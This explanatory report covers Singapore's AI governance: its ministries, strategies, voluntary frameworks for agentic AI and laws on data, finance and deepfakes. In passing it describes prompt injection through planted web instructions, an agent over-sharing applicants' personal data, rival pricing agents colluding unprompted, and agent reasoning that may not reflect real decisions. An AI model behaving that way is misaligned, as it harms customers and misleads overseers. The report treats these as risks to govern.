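# Singapore's AI governance and its role in international AI safety

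## Who makes AI policy in Singapore, and what is it trying to achieve?

Singapore's government has published national strategies and guidance on artificial intelligence since 2019. The country has not developed any frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The most advanced models that its banks, hospitals and ministries use come from abroad, so its officials work mainly on how organisations choose, test, deploy and supervise systems built by others. They also take an active part in international talks on AI safety.

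Most of the guidance consists of voluntary frameworks, which carry no penalties of their own. Officials pair it with evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Since January 2026, the guidance has also covered AI agents, systems that plan and use tools to take actions such as editing files or making payments.

### The institutions

The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) sets digital and AI policy under its minister, Josephine Teo. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a statutory board under MDDI, writes the frameworks and runs the testing programmes. IMDA's AI staff also work on diplomacy. Vanessa Wilfred, an IMDA deputy director who spoke at Concordia AI's public event *AI Governance in Singapore*, leads work on governance policy and handles IMDA's dealings with the United States, the European Union and the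 Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). She began her career as a diplomat and was on the founding team of the Singapore AI Safety Institute (Singapore AISI). The institute is based at the Digital Trust Centre, a research body, and works in partnership with IMDA.

The AI Verify Foundation works with IMDA and companies on testing. It is named after AI Verify, Singapore's framework and software toolkit for testing AI systems against governance principles. In February 2025, the foundation launched a pilot project on how to test generative AI applications (Global Compliance News, 2025).

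Other agencies are involved depending on the type of risk. *Singapore's AI Ecosystem*, a study for the Netherlands Enterprise Agency (Verstappen, 2025), describes two tiers of supervision. In one tier, IMDA, a National AI Group inside MDDI and the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) watch for risks that cut across sectors. Bias is the standard example, since a biased system does harm whether it is used to screen job applicants or support medical diagnoses. The PDPC mainly enforces the data protection law, but it also wrote the 2020 edition of the Model AI Governance Framework with IMDA.

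Each sector's regulator handles the AI risks specific to that sector. For finance, this is the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator. Banks in Singapore may not use a chatbot to promote cryptocurrency trading, for example, because financial rules forbid the promotion whether a person or a machine makes it. MAS also promotes AI. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing*, MAS chairman and Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong announced three projects in November 2026, covering financial crime, lending to small businesses, and payments that AI agents make on a customer's behalf. For the financial crime project, five banks are already pooling transaction data so that AI models can find scam patterns that no single bank could see.

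Security has a separate chain of command. Teo is also the minister in charge of the Cyber Security Agency, which leads the defence of the country's networks and essential services. A second minister, K Shanmugam, coordinates national security. AsiaOne's *Govt seeking co-operation with frontier AI firms on transparency and early warning* (2026) quotes Shanmugam as saying in October that Singapore and several other countries had asked frontier AI companies for more openness and cooperation on future threats.

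The National AI Council, a committee of ministers that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong announced in February 2026 and chairs, sits above the agencies. Mothership's *S'pore to establish National AI Council, to be chaired by PM Wong* (2026) lists the other initial members as Gan, Teo and the ministers for health, manpower, national development and transport. Singapore Budget's *Harnessing AI As A Strategic Advantage* (2026) gives the council three tasks: to direct the national AI strategy, to commission "AI Missions" in promising sectors, and to free up regulations and resources so that companies can develop and deploy AI faster. The last two are about growth, and safety comes under the council only through the first, because the national strategy has a strand on trust. Neither Shanmugam nor the ministers for defence and foreign affairs had a seat when Wong announced the membership. The council's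 brief is largely economic, so the daily work on AI safety stays with MDDI and its agencies.

### From the first strategy to the AI missions

Singapore wrote guidance for companies before it had a national strategy. *Hungary and AI Efforts and Opportunities in Comparison to Singapore* (Ferenczy, 2025) dates the start of this work to 2018, when the government convened an advisory council on the ethical use of AI and data. The council included people from Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. The first Model AI Governance Framework followed in January 2019.

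Smart Nation Singapore published the country's first national strategy, the *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, later that year. In the foreword, Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, conceded that a small country lacks the scale of large markets and research systems. His answer was for government, industry and researchers to work together to use AI in chosen sectors. The government began with five projects, in freight planning, municipal services, chronic disease, education and border clearance. It also listed a "progressive and trusted environment" among the conditions for success, so Singapore was presenting trust as an economic asset four years before Western governments began to set up AI safety institutes.

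On 4 December 2023 Wong, then deputy prime minister, launched a second strategy, written after generative AI had reached the public. Verstappen identifies three changes. Officials now treated AI as a necessity, where they had earlier called it an opportunity. They gave more attention to international research networks and shared problems such as energy use. And they moved from separate projects to building a whole system of talent, data, computing power and regulation. The second strategy also covered misuse in more detail, above all scams, cyberattacks and misinformation. Its motto, "AI for the public good, for Singapore and the world", still heads the government's policy.

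Wong announced the council and the missions in the Budget speech of 12 February 2026. The missions are government-led programmes to transform four sectors with AI: advanced manufacturing, connectivity (which includes the port and airport), finance and healthcare. CNA's *'Work has already begun,' says Josephine Teo in outlining National AI Missions* (2026) reports that Teo later said these sectors make up more than 40 per cent of Singapore's GDP. In May 2026 the ministry revised the strategy again. MDDI's *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy* (2026) lists ten priorities, among them stronger testing and safety capabilities, and a role for Singapore as a trusted place for international exchange, including as chair of ASEAN in 2027. It also records a commitment of more than S$1 billion to public AI research and training from 2025 to 2030.

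### The trusted-hub argument

Ministers' argument for the spending on safety starts from Singapore's constraints. In the Budget speech, published as Singapore Budget's *C. Harness AI As A Strategic Advantage*, Wong named few natural resources, a rapidly ageing population and a tight labour market as constraints that AI might ease. He added that Singapore's advantage lies in deploying AI well and quickly, not in building the largest frontier models.

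Teo (2026), in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, took the argument further before an audience of safety researchers in May 2026. She said that ignoring AI is riskiest for countries with few resources, yet Singapore "will not, and cannot" outspend the biggest spenders. While other countries compete on market size, computing power or capital, Singapore would compete on trust. The reasoning is that hospitals, banks and transport operators will build AI into important systems only if they have confidence in it, so a country that can provide that confidence will see more adoption and attract more of the companies that want to sell to these customers. Teo therefore called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition" and rejected the idea that it acts as a brake.

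The argument depends on companies and researchers coming to prefer a well-governed location to one that simply moves faster. Teo said only that they "may ultimately" do so. If they do not, safety becomes a burden that Singapore bears and its rivals avoid.

In the same speech, Teo raised a concern that has less to do with attracting business. A few companies and countries hold most of the world's advanced AI capability, and a government that relies on their systems may have little idea how they work when something goes wrong. She concluded that governments need enough technical staff to judge the risks themselves, and that small countries can influence international norms if they act together. Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, similarly concluded in its July 2025 report *State of AI Safety in Singapore* that smaller states can help shape safety norms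 even while global discussion centres on the few countries that develop frontier models. By this reasoning, Singapore would have grounds to invest in safety even if doing so attracted no companies.

### The air-hub comparison

Teo's favourite analogy is aviation. On a panel of digital ministers and officials on 20 February 2026, she pointed out that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus (Teo, 2026, *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). It still has to care how safely manufacturers build aircraft, how well engineers maintain them and how controllers manage the traffic, because millions of passengers pass through its airport. Its air hub could not thrive without all three. Teo said that a country that wants its region to adopt AI widely likewise has to understand how to reduce the risks, whoever owns the technology.

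The comparison with aviation explains Singapore's motive well but is an incomplete guide to what Singapore can do. States can make an airline show that its aircraft meet binding international standards, inspect a plane on the ground and refuse it permission to fly. Singapore has no comparable power over a frontier model that a company trains in California or Hangzhou and supplies over the internet, and its main frameworks for AI are voluntary. Teo has acknowledged much of this. In remarks reported in AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026), she credited the safety of flying to "hundreds, if not thousands of standards and regulations". She said that AI would need similar arrangements "in time to come", and that the safeguards were still taking shape. Read closely, the comparison supports firmer rules than Singapore has today.

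Teo gave the February panel a practical reason for not writing rules now, which was that badly aimed rules slow innovation and lead citizens to believe that the government has protected them when it has not. But she also thought it unreasonable to expect people who use AI to set their own safety conditions, when a family that buys a sofa from IKEA can rely on the shop to have tested it. Teo left open the question policymakers therefore have to decide, which is where along the chain from developer to user a requirement should be mandatory and where insurance or an industry scheme would work better.

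### Does good governance bring in investment?

A simpler, economic reading of Singapore's policy is that governance guidance is one more thing the country offers investors. Verstappen places it in a tradition of business-friendly policy dating from independence in 1965, and finds that officials design their AI guidance both to build public confidence and to preserve that environment. Ministers hardly dispute this motive, but it is harder to tell whether the guidance has the effect they hope for.

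In February 2026 Wong said that more than 60 firms had AI "centres of excellence" in Singapore, and the government's web page, Smart Nation Singapore's *National AI Strategy*, now puts the number above 70. The Business Times' *Singapore courts AI firms in edge over its rival Hong Kong* (2026) reports Bloomberg figures showing that more than 40 AI companies opened or announced an office in Singapore in 2026. Almost half were American, about a fifth were European, and far fewer were Chinese.

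Companies and officials give mixed reasons, however, and several have nothing to do with AI governance. One is access to American models. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Hong Kong, Anthropic does not offer its Claude models there, and Goldman Sachs cut off its Hong Kong staff from Anthropic's services in April 2026. Singapore gains from those decisions, but American companies made them for their own reasons. Another is help from the Economic Development Board, the investment promotion agency, which assigns each newcomer an account manager. Sujith Abraham, who runs the Asia-Pacific business of the start-up Sierra, told Bloomberg that the board's introductions to banks and public agencies saved work that could have taken years. The French developer Mistral stressed demand. It expects more business from Asian governments and companies that want to control the AI they depend on, according to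 The Straits Times' *Mistral expands Singapore operations with science hub to tap demand*.

The best testimony for the governance argument comes from Deep Thomas, chief data and analytics officer for JPMorgan Chase in Asia-Pacific, who said that Singapore stands out for deploying AI safely in regulated industries because it has long practice in balancing innovation with governance. This supports Teo's claim about trust, but it is weaker evidence for the voluntary frameworks, since MAS regulates banks in Singapore under binding financial law. None of the figures separates the effect of AI guidance from the effects of tax, location, political stability or the rule of law, and most of the new offices opened years after the first framework appeared.

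It is also not yet clear how much Singapore will benefit from the arrival of frontier AI companies. The Business Times found that five of Anthropic's first 12 job advertisements in Singapore were in sales and most of the others were in finance. Pushan Dutt, an economist at the business school Insead, expects little knowledge to pass from frontier companies to local ones in the short term, but he thinks the gains could be large if Singapore's banks, hospitals and manufacturers learn to use AI well.

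The way IMDA wrote the frameworks is a better sign of how closely governance and investment are connected. According to Verstappen, Google advised on the 2020 edition and Microsoft on the 2024 edition for generative AI. These are the two companies that Wong named in the Budget speech as having set up AI centres in Singapore. Working with such companies lets officials learn about technical problems early. It also means that the companies they most want to attract help write the guidance.

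## What do Singapore's voluntary AI frameworks ask organisations to do?

Those companies helped to write the Model AI Governance Framework, which now has three editions. The first covers traditional AI, meaning models that make predictions from past data, such as credit-scoring systems. Officials later wrote one for generative AI, which produces text, images and other media, and one for AI agents. The newer editions build on the older ones without replacing them, so a bank that uses an agent to screen loan applications has reason to read all three.

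The frameworks are voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The editions on traditional AI and AI agents are for organisations that deploy AI. The generative AI edition is also for model developers and governments, and much of it proposes policies that no single firm could carry out.

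### Traditional AI: how closely should people supervise it?

The current text for traditional AI is PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), which revises the version that officials released in Davos a year earlier. It is for organisations that deploy AI at scale, so it does not cover a company whose office software gains an AI feature in an update.

The PDPC's two principles are that organisations using AI in decisions should make the process explainable, transparent and fair, and that they should put human well-being and safety first when they design and deploy AI. The commission accepts that perfect explainability, transparency and fairness are impossible, so it asks organisations to come as close as they can. It also sets out four areas of practice: internal governance, the level of human involvement, operations management, and communication with customers and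 other stakeholders.

Internal governance means giving specific people responsibility for each stage of an AI project, along with the training and resources to do the job. Mastercard, one of the PDPC's examples, scores every proposed AI project for risk. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the chief data, privacy and information security officers, while low-risk ones go straight to development.

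Operations management covers the data and the model. Organisations should know where their data came from, look for bias in it, and test a model on data they did not use to train it. The PDPC describes how pymetrics, which sells software for assessing job applicants, applies a test from American employment practice called the four-fifths rule. If a model selects 50 out of 100 qualified men, it must select at least 40 out of 100 qualified women. These checks cost money, and the PDPC advises organisations to concentrate them on the features that affect people most.

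The advice on communication is to tell customers when a product uses AI, explain how its decisions may affect them, and give them a way to challenge important decisions. The explanation need not be technical. A rejected borrower may learn less from a description of the algorithm than from hearing that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15 per cent lower.

The most distinctive part of the text is its method for choosing the level of human involvement. An organisation first decides what it wants from the AI, such as lower costs or more consistent decisions. It then places the system on a two-by-two matrix according to how likely a decision is to cause harm and how severe that harm would be. It uses this assessment to choose among three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the AI only recommends, as when it suggests a diagnosis and a doctor makes the final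 decision. With a human over the loop, a person supervises and can step in, as a driver can depart from a navigation system's planned route. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can override it.

The PDPC gives the example of an online shop that wants AI to recommend food products. A poor recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy. The shop can therefore let the AI make recommendations without human oversight, and review that decision from time to time.

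The matrix doesn't settle harder cases, because the PDPC does not prescribe a level of supervision for each of the four boxes. A firm facing a harm that is very unlikely but very severe has to use its own judgement. Each firm also defines harm for itself, and the commission lets it consider whether human review is practical. The ride-hailing company Grab told the commission that its system made more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, far too many for people to check, and that a poor match rarely endangered anyone. Grab's decision to leave people out of the loop is easy to accept because the harm is small. High-speed financial trading, which the PDPC also mentions, is just as hard to supervise, but its mistakes can be very expensive. For safety-critical systems, the commission recommends that a person should be able to take control or, where that is impossible, that the system should be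 able to shut down safely. AI agents have since made decisions that are both fast and consequential much more common.

### Generative AI: who is responsible for what?

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation released a draft of the generative edition in January 2024 and published the final text on 30 May after a public consultation, according to National Law Review's *Singapore Publishes Generative AI Model Governance Framework*. The final text, AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024), has nine dimensions.

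| Dimension | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Accountability | Divide responsibility according to control, and provide redress when something goes wrong |
| Data | Clarify how privacy and copyright rules apply to training data, and check its quality |
| Trusted development and deployment | Adopt common safety practices, evaluate models and disclose the main facts about them |
| Incident reporting | Let outsiders report flaws, and notify the public or the authorities of serious incidents |
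| Testing and assurance | Use independent testers who work to common standards |
| Security | Adapt software security to attacks on the model itself |
| Content provenance | Show people where content came from, for example through digital watermarks |
| Safety and alignment research | Invest in ways to keep models in line with human intentions and values |
| AI for public good | Widen access, improve public services, train workers and limit environmental costs |

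The first dimension covers how to divide responsibility among the parties involved in an AI system, which the 2020 text treats only briefly. A hospital, for example, may get its chatbot from a software firm that built it on another company's model and runs it on a third company's servers. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA propose making each party responsible for what it controls. They take the idea from cloud computing, where providers set out which security tasks they handle and which the customer handles.

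The framework asks model developers to lead in drawing up a similar division of responsibility for AI, because they know most about their own models. Application deployers, which here include firms that build applications as well as those that offer them to users, are responsible for their own layer. They should assess the risks of their particular use, add safeguards such as filters, and test the product in its own field. By the same logic, their share is larger when they use an open-weights model, which they can download and modify. The framework advises them to get such models from reputable platforms to reduce the risk that somebody has tampered with the files. Cloud companies look after the infrastructure, and users have to follow the terms of use.

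No division of tasks will cover every accident, so the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA also discuss compensation. Several developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had already agreed to cover customers against some copyright claims. The Foundation and IMDA suggest studying no-fault insurance, which pays out whoever is to blame. They acknowledge that the division of tasks still needs to be worked out in detail. A deployer therefore has a principle to use in negotiations with suppliers, but has to settle the terms by contract.

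The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA also propose a standard disclosure, which they compare to a food label, so that deployers know what they are buying. It would cover the training data, computing infrastructure, evaluation results, safety measures, known risks, intended use and protection of user data. They model the reporting of flaws on cybersecurity, where an outside researcher who finds a weakness typically gives the software's owner 90 days to fix it before publication. All of this depends on developers' cooperation. If a foreign developer declines to provide the label, a Singaporean firm can do little except buy from somebody else.

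Two passages go well beyond the concerns of an ordinary business. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA want developers to be more open with governments about advanced models that could affect national security or society, and they invite policymakers to set risk thresholds above which extra oversight would apply. They also call for research into evaluations that detect dangerous abilities early, such as copying itself without human help in the case of an AI system, and they mention future catastrophic risks alongside bias and false output. Since 2023, governments and scientists, mainly Western ones, have argued that frontier AI may cause severe harm and needs government-backed testing. By May 2024, Singapore had adopted part of this view in its industry guidance, though it proposed no risk threshold of its own.

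### AI agents: the four dimensions

Teo launched the agentic edition in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presented it as the world's first comprehensive guide for enterprises that deploy agents. The current text is version 1.5 of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It returns to the 2020 text's audience of organisations that deploy the technology, whether they build or buy their agents.

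IMDA separates two properties that determine how much damage an agent can do. An agent's action-space is the range of things it can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Its autonomy is how much it decides for itself how to reach a goal. A programming agent that can only read files has a small action-space, even if it chooses freely which files to read, while one that can browse the web, write code and release it to customers has a large action-space. Requiring approval at every step would reduce the second agent's autonomy without removing any of its tools.

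The first dimension is to assess and bound the risks in advance. IMDA lists factors that make a failure more serious, including access to sensitive data, the ability to change records as well as read them, and actions that are hard to undo. Other factors make failure more likely, such as a complex task or contact with outside websites where an attacker could plant instructions. After weighing these factors, an organisation should give each agent only the tools and data it needs. Each agent should also have its own digital identity, tied to a person or department, and employees who delegate tasks should not be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

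One of IMDA's case studies shows how a firm might use such an assessment to set limits on an agent. Dayos, an automation company based in Singapore, scored each type of internal IT request by how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. Its agent handles password resets and other simple requests, about 60 per cent of the total, without an engineer. For another 30 per cent, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes.

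The second dimension is to make people meaningfully accountable. IMDA wants senior managers to decide what agents may be used for, product teams to build and test them, security teams to set minimum protections, and staff to use them responsibly and report faults. Contracts with suppliers should make clear who is responsible for security and data protection. Organisations should decide when an agent must stop and wait for approval. At Bank of Singapore, OCBC's private banking arm, agents read clients' tax and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from, but employees check the draft and make every decision.

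Third, IMDA asks organisations to use technical controls. Where possible, these should build limits into the system, for example by denying an agent access to a tool, rather than rely only on instructions that the agent may disregard. The Hong Kong company Terminal 3 does this for payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorised limits.

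IMDA asks organisations to test all the steps an agent takes, as well as its final answer. Google and three Singapore government agencies saw the need for this when they tested an agent that helps people apply for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, it entered personal details that the application did not need. Its recorded reasoning showed that it sometimes assumed it had to include everything it knew. After testing, organisations should introduce agents gradually. The Government Technology Agency (GovTech), for example, gave coding agents to its own staff first, on lower-risk systems and without connections to external tools. Organisations should then monitor the agents in use and review any change to them, since a small adjustment to one agent can disrupt others.

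The fourth dimension concerns end users. Members of the public who deal with an agent mainly need to know what it is and what it can do. Employees who work with agents also need training, partly so that they keep their own skills. IMDA warns that agents are taking over the entry-level tasks through which new staff learn a job, and that a firm may have nobody who can do the work by hand if the agents break down.

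### The updates of May and June 2026

IMDA issued version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary, highlights more than ten case studies and new advice on multi-agent systems, third-party agents, and excessive trust in automation.

The material on multi-agent systems covers failures that tests of a single agent would miss. Two agents may interpret the same request differently or pursue conflicting goals. IMDA also says that pricing agents at rival companies could settle on higher prices without anyone telling them to collude. The other, more practical additions include advice on choosing between built-in limits and prompts, a procedure for reviewing changes, and ways to check whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

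On 5 June the agency updated version 1.5 again. The list of changes has one entry that was not in IMDA's May text, a case study from the drug company MSD. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency and applies stricter checks at the higher levels. By default, it also confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's system.

Another case study covers OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people direct through chat apps such as Telegram. It came with few security controls. IMDA drew on the experience of GovTech, the Cyber Security Agency (CSA), Grab, Microsoft, Tencent and others who had experimented with it. IMDA's advice to organisations includes not installing it on work devices that hold sensitive data and not creating one all-powerful agent. On 28 May, CSA's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) directed readers to the case study. One advantage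 of voluntary guidance is that officials can adapt it to a particular product within months, as they did here.

The case studies make the advice easier to copy, but they are weak evidence that it works. Most are companies' descriptions of their own systems. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, and the compliance firm Cyber Sierra reports cutting a task of more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. None of the case studies in IMDA's text gives error or incident rates from before and after a company introduced the controls.

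### An example: a customer-service agent that issues refunds

Suppose an online retailer wants an AI agent to handle complaints and pay refunds. The sums and some other details below are invented, but the safeguards follow IMDA's advice.

The retailer would begin by assessing the risk, which is considerable because the agent makes payments, reads personal data and takes messages from strangers, some of whom will try to trick it. Money paid to a dishonest customer may be hard to recover. The retailer would therefore let the agent see only the orders of the customer it was dealing with and send money only to the card used for the purchase. The agent would follow a fixed procedure of finding the order, checking it against the refund policy, calculating the amount and paying. The payment system would refuse any refund above S$100 without an employee's approval, even if a customer had persuaded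 the agent to pay it. The agent would have its own login, registered to the head of customer service, and staff could take the agent offline.

The S$100 limit is also the main approval point, though the guidance leaves open which payments need approval. IMDA gives payments as an example of irreversible actions that may need human approval. According to the news site People Matters, its advice on OpenClaw also recommends human approval for high-risk activities such as financial transactions. If the retailer applied this to every refund, the agent would save little work. But IMDA also describes requiring approval only for payments above a set amount, and a retailer could reasonably let the agent make small refunds on that basis. It might also require approval for unusual cases, such as a third refund to the same customer in a month. The employee would see a short summary with the order, the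 amount, the reason and any warning signs. If no employee was available, the system would withhold the payment.

Before the launch, testers would run whole conversations many times, because an agent may not always treat the same complaint the same way. The tests would include honest claims, claims just above the limit, false receipts and messages containing hidden instructions. Testers would check that the agent paid the correct sum, used the right tools in the right order and referred cases to staff when it should. They would also try to make it reveal another customer's order. If the retailer had a second agent to prevent excessive refunds, they would test the two together, since IMDA uses such a pair to show how agents with different goals can obstruct each other.

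The retailer might start with a small group of customers and inexpensive goods. Its logs would record the conversation, the data the agent consulted, each attempted payment, and who approved it and when. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. After repeated attempts to open other customers' orders, the retailer would stop the agent until somebody had investigated, while a slight rise in refunds could wait for a scheduled review. Rewording the agent's instructions would need a light check, but if the supplier replaced the underlying model, the retailer might have to repeat the full review.

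The retailer would tell customers at the start of the chat that they were dealing with an agent, what it could decide, how their data would be used and how to reach a person. It would train customer-service staff to recognise the agent's typical mistakes, and have them keep processing some refunds themselves so that the business could carry on if the agent broke down.

IMDA leaves the most difficult judgements to the retailer. It does not recommend a limit for automatic refunds, a tolerable rate of mistakes or a sufficient number of tests. The retailer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its view may differ from its customers' because it saves money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. The framework does not require the retailer to show its assessment to anyone outside the company. How to apportion legal liability for an agent's actions is an open question, according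 to Rajah & Tann Asia.

### Can approval become a routine click?

The employee who approves the larger refunds is a weak point in this design. If the agent is right about 198 of the 200 requests that arrive in a day, an employee who approves everything without reading it will be right 99 per cent of the time and will finish sooner. MDDI calls this problem automation bias, the tendency to over-trust an automated system that has been reliable in the past. The problem gets worse as the agent improves, because the reviewer sees fewer mistakes and has less reason to look for them.

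IMDA raises this objection itself. It accepts that people cannot continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them, and that constant approval requests cause fatigue. This is a change from 2020, when the PDPC presented a human in the loop as the arrangement with the most control. IMDA now regards human approval as a safeguard that organisations must audit in its own right.

Part of its solution is to ask people for approval less often. Tencent's coding assistant can read files without permission but needs approval to change them, and users can relax or tighten the settings for each project. GovTech found that its approvers had too much to take in, so it let agents run some commands without approval in a sealed-off part of the computer. Another part is to make each request easier to judge. Tencent's assistant explains complicated commands in plain language, including any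 side effects. For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests organisations could require reviewers to write down a reason before approving or rejecting them.

IMDA also wants organisations to check the reviewers. Organisations can measure how often each reviewer rejects or changes an agent's proposals, how quickly each one responds, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Reviewers need enough expertise to recognise a bad proposal, and should know that an agent's written account of its reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. Automated monitoring, sometimes by other agents, provides a further check.

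These measures are sensible, but the results will be hard to interpret. A low rejection rate may mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good. Quick responses are a bad sign only in difficult cases, and an employee who knows about the timer can wait a few seconds before clicking. The retailer could learn more by planting wrong requests in the queue and counting how many the reviewer catches, but IMDA's list doesn't include this check. Using agents to monitor other agents may catch more errors, but it also gives people another automated system to trust too much.

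Limits built into the system are more dependable, because they work even when nobody is paying attention. A daily cap on the agent's total payouts would limit the retailer's losses even if the employee approved every request. The cap would not help a customer whose valid claim the agent had rejected. That claim would never reach the employee, because there would be no payment to approve, and the customer would have to rely on the human contact whose details IMDA asks organisations to provide.

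## Which rules on AI are legally binding in Singapore?

Singapore has no general AI act, and its voluntary frameworks are not legally enforceable. If an AI agent wrongly rejects a customer's refund claim, for example, the customer has to base any legal claim on the contract of sale or some other existing law. Several statutes do apply to AI, mostly because they regulate something that AI systems use or produce, such as personal data or images of real people.

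MDDI prefers to rely on these laws where it can. In a written answer to Parliament on 7 July 2026, MDDI (2026) said that the need for regulation depends on how people deploy a technology, what harm it may do and whether existing measures deal with that harm. For instance, employers who use AI tools will have to meet the same fair-employment requirements as other employers under the upcoming Workplace Fairness Act. The ministry promised new measures where it finds the existing ones inadequate and can design a suitable response.

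Four statutes and one set of financial guidelines matter most for AI.

| Instrument | Who it covers | What triggers the duty | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Data Protection Act 2012 | Private organisations | Collecting, using or disclosing personal data | A penalty of up to S$1 million or, for larger organisations, 10 per cent of annual turnover in Singapore if that is higher |
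| MAS guidelines on AI risk, from October 2027 | All financial institutions | Using AI | No penalty of their own, but MAS can take poor observance into account when it supervises an institution |
| Cybersecurity Act 2018 | Owners of designated critical computer systems | Designation, and then any cybersecurity incident | For failing to report an incident, a fine of up to S$100,000, up to two years in prison, or both, under the Act as passed |
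| Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Act 2024 | Anyone who publishes online election advertising, and the services that carry it | A realistic fake of a candidate during an election period | Up to S$1 million for a social media service that disobeys an order; for others, up to S$1,000, 12 months in prison, or both |
| Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025 | People who post harmful content, group administrators and platforms | An official direction or a victim's notice | Prosecution for disobeying a direction, blocking of the service, and damages |

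### Personal data

Yee (2026), in *Singapore's Digital & AI Governance*, calls data protection the primary source of binding duties on AI where personal data is involved. The Personal Data Protection Act (PDPA) applies from collecting training data to monitoring a finished product. An organisation generally needs people's consent to use their data, unless the law deems them to have consented or an exception applies, such as those for research and business improvement.

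The PDPC has issued two sets of guidelines on how the Act applies to AI. The first, from March 2024, covers systems that make recommendations or decisions, but not generative AI (Data Protection Report, 2024). The second, from 20 July 2026, addresses the privacy problems raised by training large models on personal data. The new guidelines are advisory, but they interpret binding obligations, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out, so an organisation that ignores them risks breaking the Act.

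Suppose a food delivery company wants to fine-tune a chatbot on a large store of its customers' messages. The PDPC now considers a line in a privacy policy about "new product development" too vague to obtain consent for large-scale training. The company would have to tell customers which data it will use, how it will train the model on that data and what the model does. It also could not refuse to deliver to people who object to the training, unless it reasonably needed their consent to provide the service.

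The company must give this notice only if it relies on consent, so it could try to bring the project under the business improvement exception instead. It could also anonymise the messages, because the PDPA does not cover anonymised data. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI* (2026) says the guidance also covers web scraping, in which developers copy large amounts of material from public websites.

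The Act protects people whose data a system uses, which is only part of AI safety. A chatbot trained entirely on anonymised records could give dangerous medical advice without breaching the Act.

### Banks and insurers

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to every financial institution and every form of AI, including agents. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, institutions must have their oversight and risk management systems ready by 7 October 2027, and the controls for each stage of an AI system's life by 7 October 2028.

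MAS expects each institution to keep an inventory of its AI uses, recording the approved purposes, the training data and the people accountable. The institution should then assess the risk of each use and choose controls to match. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* reports that a tool that proofreads emails needs only a basic policy, such as a ban on entering confidential information, while a model that helps decide who gets a loan or an insurance policy needs much stricter testing, including checks for bias.

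The provisions on suppliers are the most relevant to frontier AI. A bank remains accountable for AI that another company built or runs. If it cannot keep the risk of an outside service within its limits, it should consider restricting, suspending or replacing the service, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*. This gives banks a reason to demand information from foreign developers, over whom MAS has no direct authority.

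The guidelines are not law, although newspapers describe them as rules. MAS does not treat a breach of its guidelines as an offence or impose a civil penalty for it. But it considers how well an institution follows them when assessing the institution's risk, and a bank needs a licence from MAS to operate. A bank therefore has far stronger reasons to comply than an online retailer has to follow IMDA's advice.

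During the consultation, ASIFMA (2026), an association of financial firms in Asia, asked MAS to build on its existing technology-risk guidelines and to call for new governance structures only where absolutely necessary. The final text accommodates the second request by letting institutions use their existing committees if those provide adequate oversight. MAS has left some questions about AI agents for later and plans to consult the industry on them in 2027.

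### Power, water and other essential services

The Cybersecurity Act protects critical information infrastructure, the computer systems that essential services such as electricity and water depend on. Once the Commissioner of Cybersecurity designates a system, its owner must report incidents, arrange audits and assess risks. These duties are the same whether the attacker is a person or an AI agent.

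Members of Parliament have asked whether this is enough. In questions for the 5 May sitting, they referred to Anthropic's Mythos model and asked what warning the government would have of AI systems able to steal data or disrupt infrastructure (MDDI, 2026). In October, Teo told Parliament that CSA had strengthened its requirements for infrastructure owners and was sharing intelligence on active threats with them. Nobody had reported an unsupervised AI agent attacking a government agency.

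The Act defines an incident as something done to a computer without lawful authority, so it may not cover AI failures that involve no attack. If a water company permits an AI agent to adjust its pumps and the agent makes a serious mistake, the company may have nothing to report. The government is studying how to use existing reporting channels to identify incidents involving AI, and whether it needs additional ones.

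### Election deepfakes

The election law is the clearest case of Singapore legislating against a specific misuse of AI. Parliament passed it in October 2024, and MDDI cites it as an example of the government acting where existing law falls short. It bans online election advertising that uses digitally generated or manipulated content to show a candidate saying or doing something they did not. The content must be realistic enough for some members of the public to believe it, so the ban does not cover obvious cartoons.

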